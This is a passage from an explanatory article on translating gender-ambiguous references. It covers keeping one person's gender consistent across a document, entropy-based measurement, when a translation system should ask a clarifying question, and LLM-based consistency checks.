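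A safer design detects the ambiguity separately, as Garg and colleagues do, and takes p from somewhere other than the translation model. For the mechanic, p could come from a workforce statistic or be set to 0.5. Even a rough figure of 0.3 leads to the right decision here, because the rule depends only on whether p is above or below 10%.

### One person, several mentions

When the system chooses a gender separately for each sentence, a longer text is more likely to refer to the same person with different genders. If a letter mentions the mechanic five times and the system makes a random 50/50 choice each time, all five mentions agree only 6.25% of the time (0.5⁵ + 0.5⁵).

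The uncertainty therefore has to be about the person, not each word. A system that chooses the mechanic's gender once per letter would write five masculine forms in half of the letters and five feminine forms in the other half. Each mention is still feminine 50% of the time, so testing one mention at a time can't distinguish this system from one that chooses the gender separately for each mention. Measuring the entropy over the whole letter can, because it is ln 2 (0.69 nats) for one choice and five times that (3.47 nats) for five independent choices.

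Always choosing the more likely form doesn't guarantee consistency either. If the letter calls the same person "the mechanic" in one sentence and "the babysitter" in another, a system that follows stereotypes may write "el mecánico" and then "la niñera". *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) extends the consistency requirement to other choices, such as the level of formality, which should also stay the same throughout a document.

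Treating each mention separately can also keep the system from asking when it should. Suppose each wrong form carries a penalty of 2, so that five carry 10, and a question carries a penalty of 1. With two genders, the more likely form is wrong at most half the time, so the expected penalty for a single mention is at most 1. A system that applies the rule to each mention therefore never asks, because the expected penalty never exceeds that of a question. If the system instead applies the rule to the person, a 40% chance of error gives an expected penalty of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it asks one question, which settles all five mentions.

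To work this way, a system has to link every mention to the right person. Garg and colleagues do this within a sentence, but a letter needs links across sentences. The system also has to revise earlier sentences when a later one reveals someone's gender. If the fifth sentence uses "she", the mentions in the first four must become feminine too. A system that has already sent out those sentences can't make that change.

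Automatic checks can find some of the failures. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses a language model to list every recurring person or term in a translated document, collect all the ways the translation refers to each, and flag conflicts. The instructions tell the model to judge consistency, not correctness, so a letter that calls a female mechanic "el mecánico" five times would pass.
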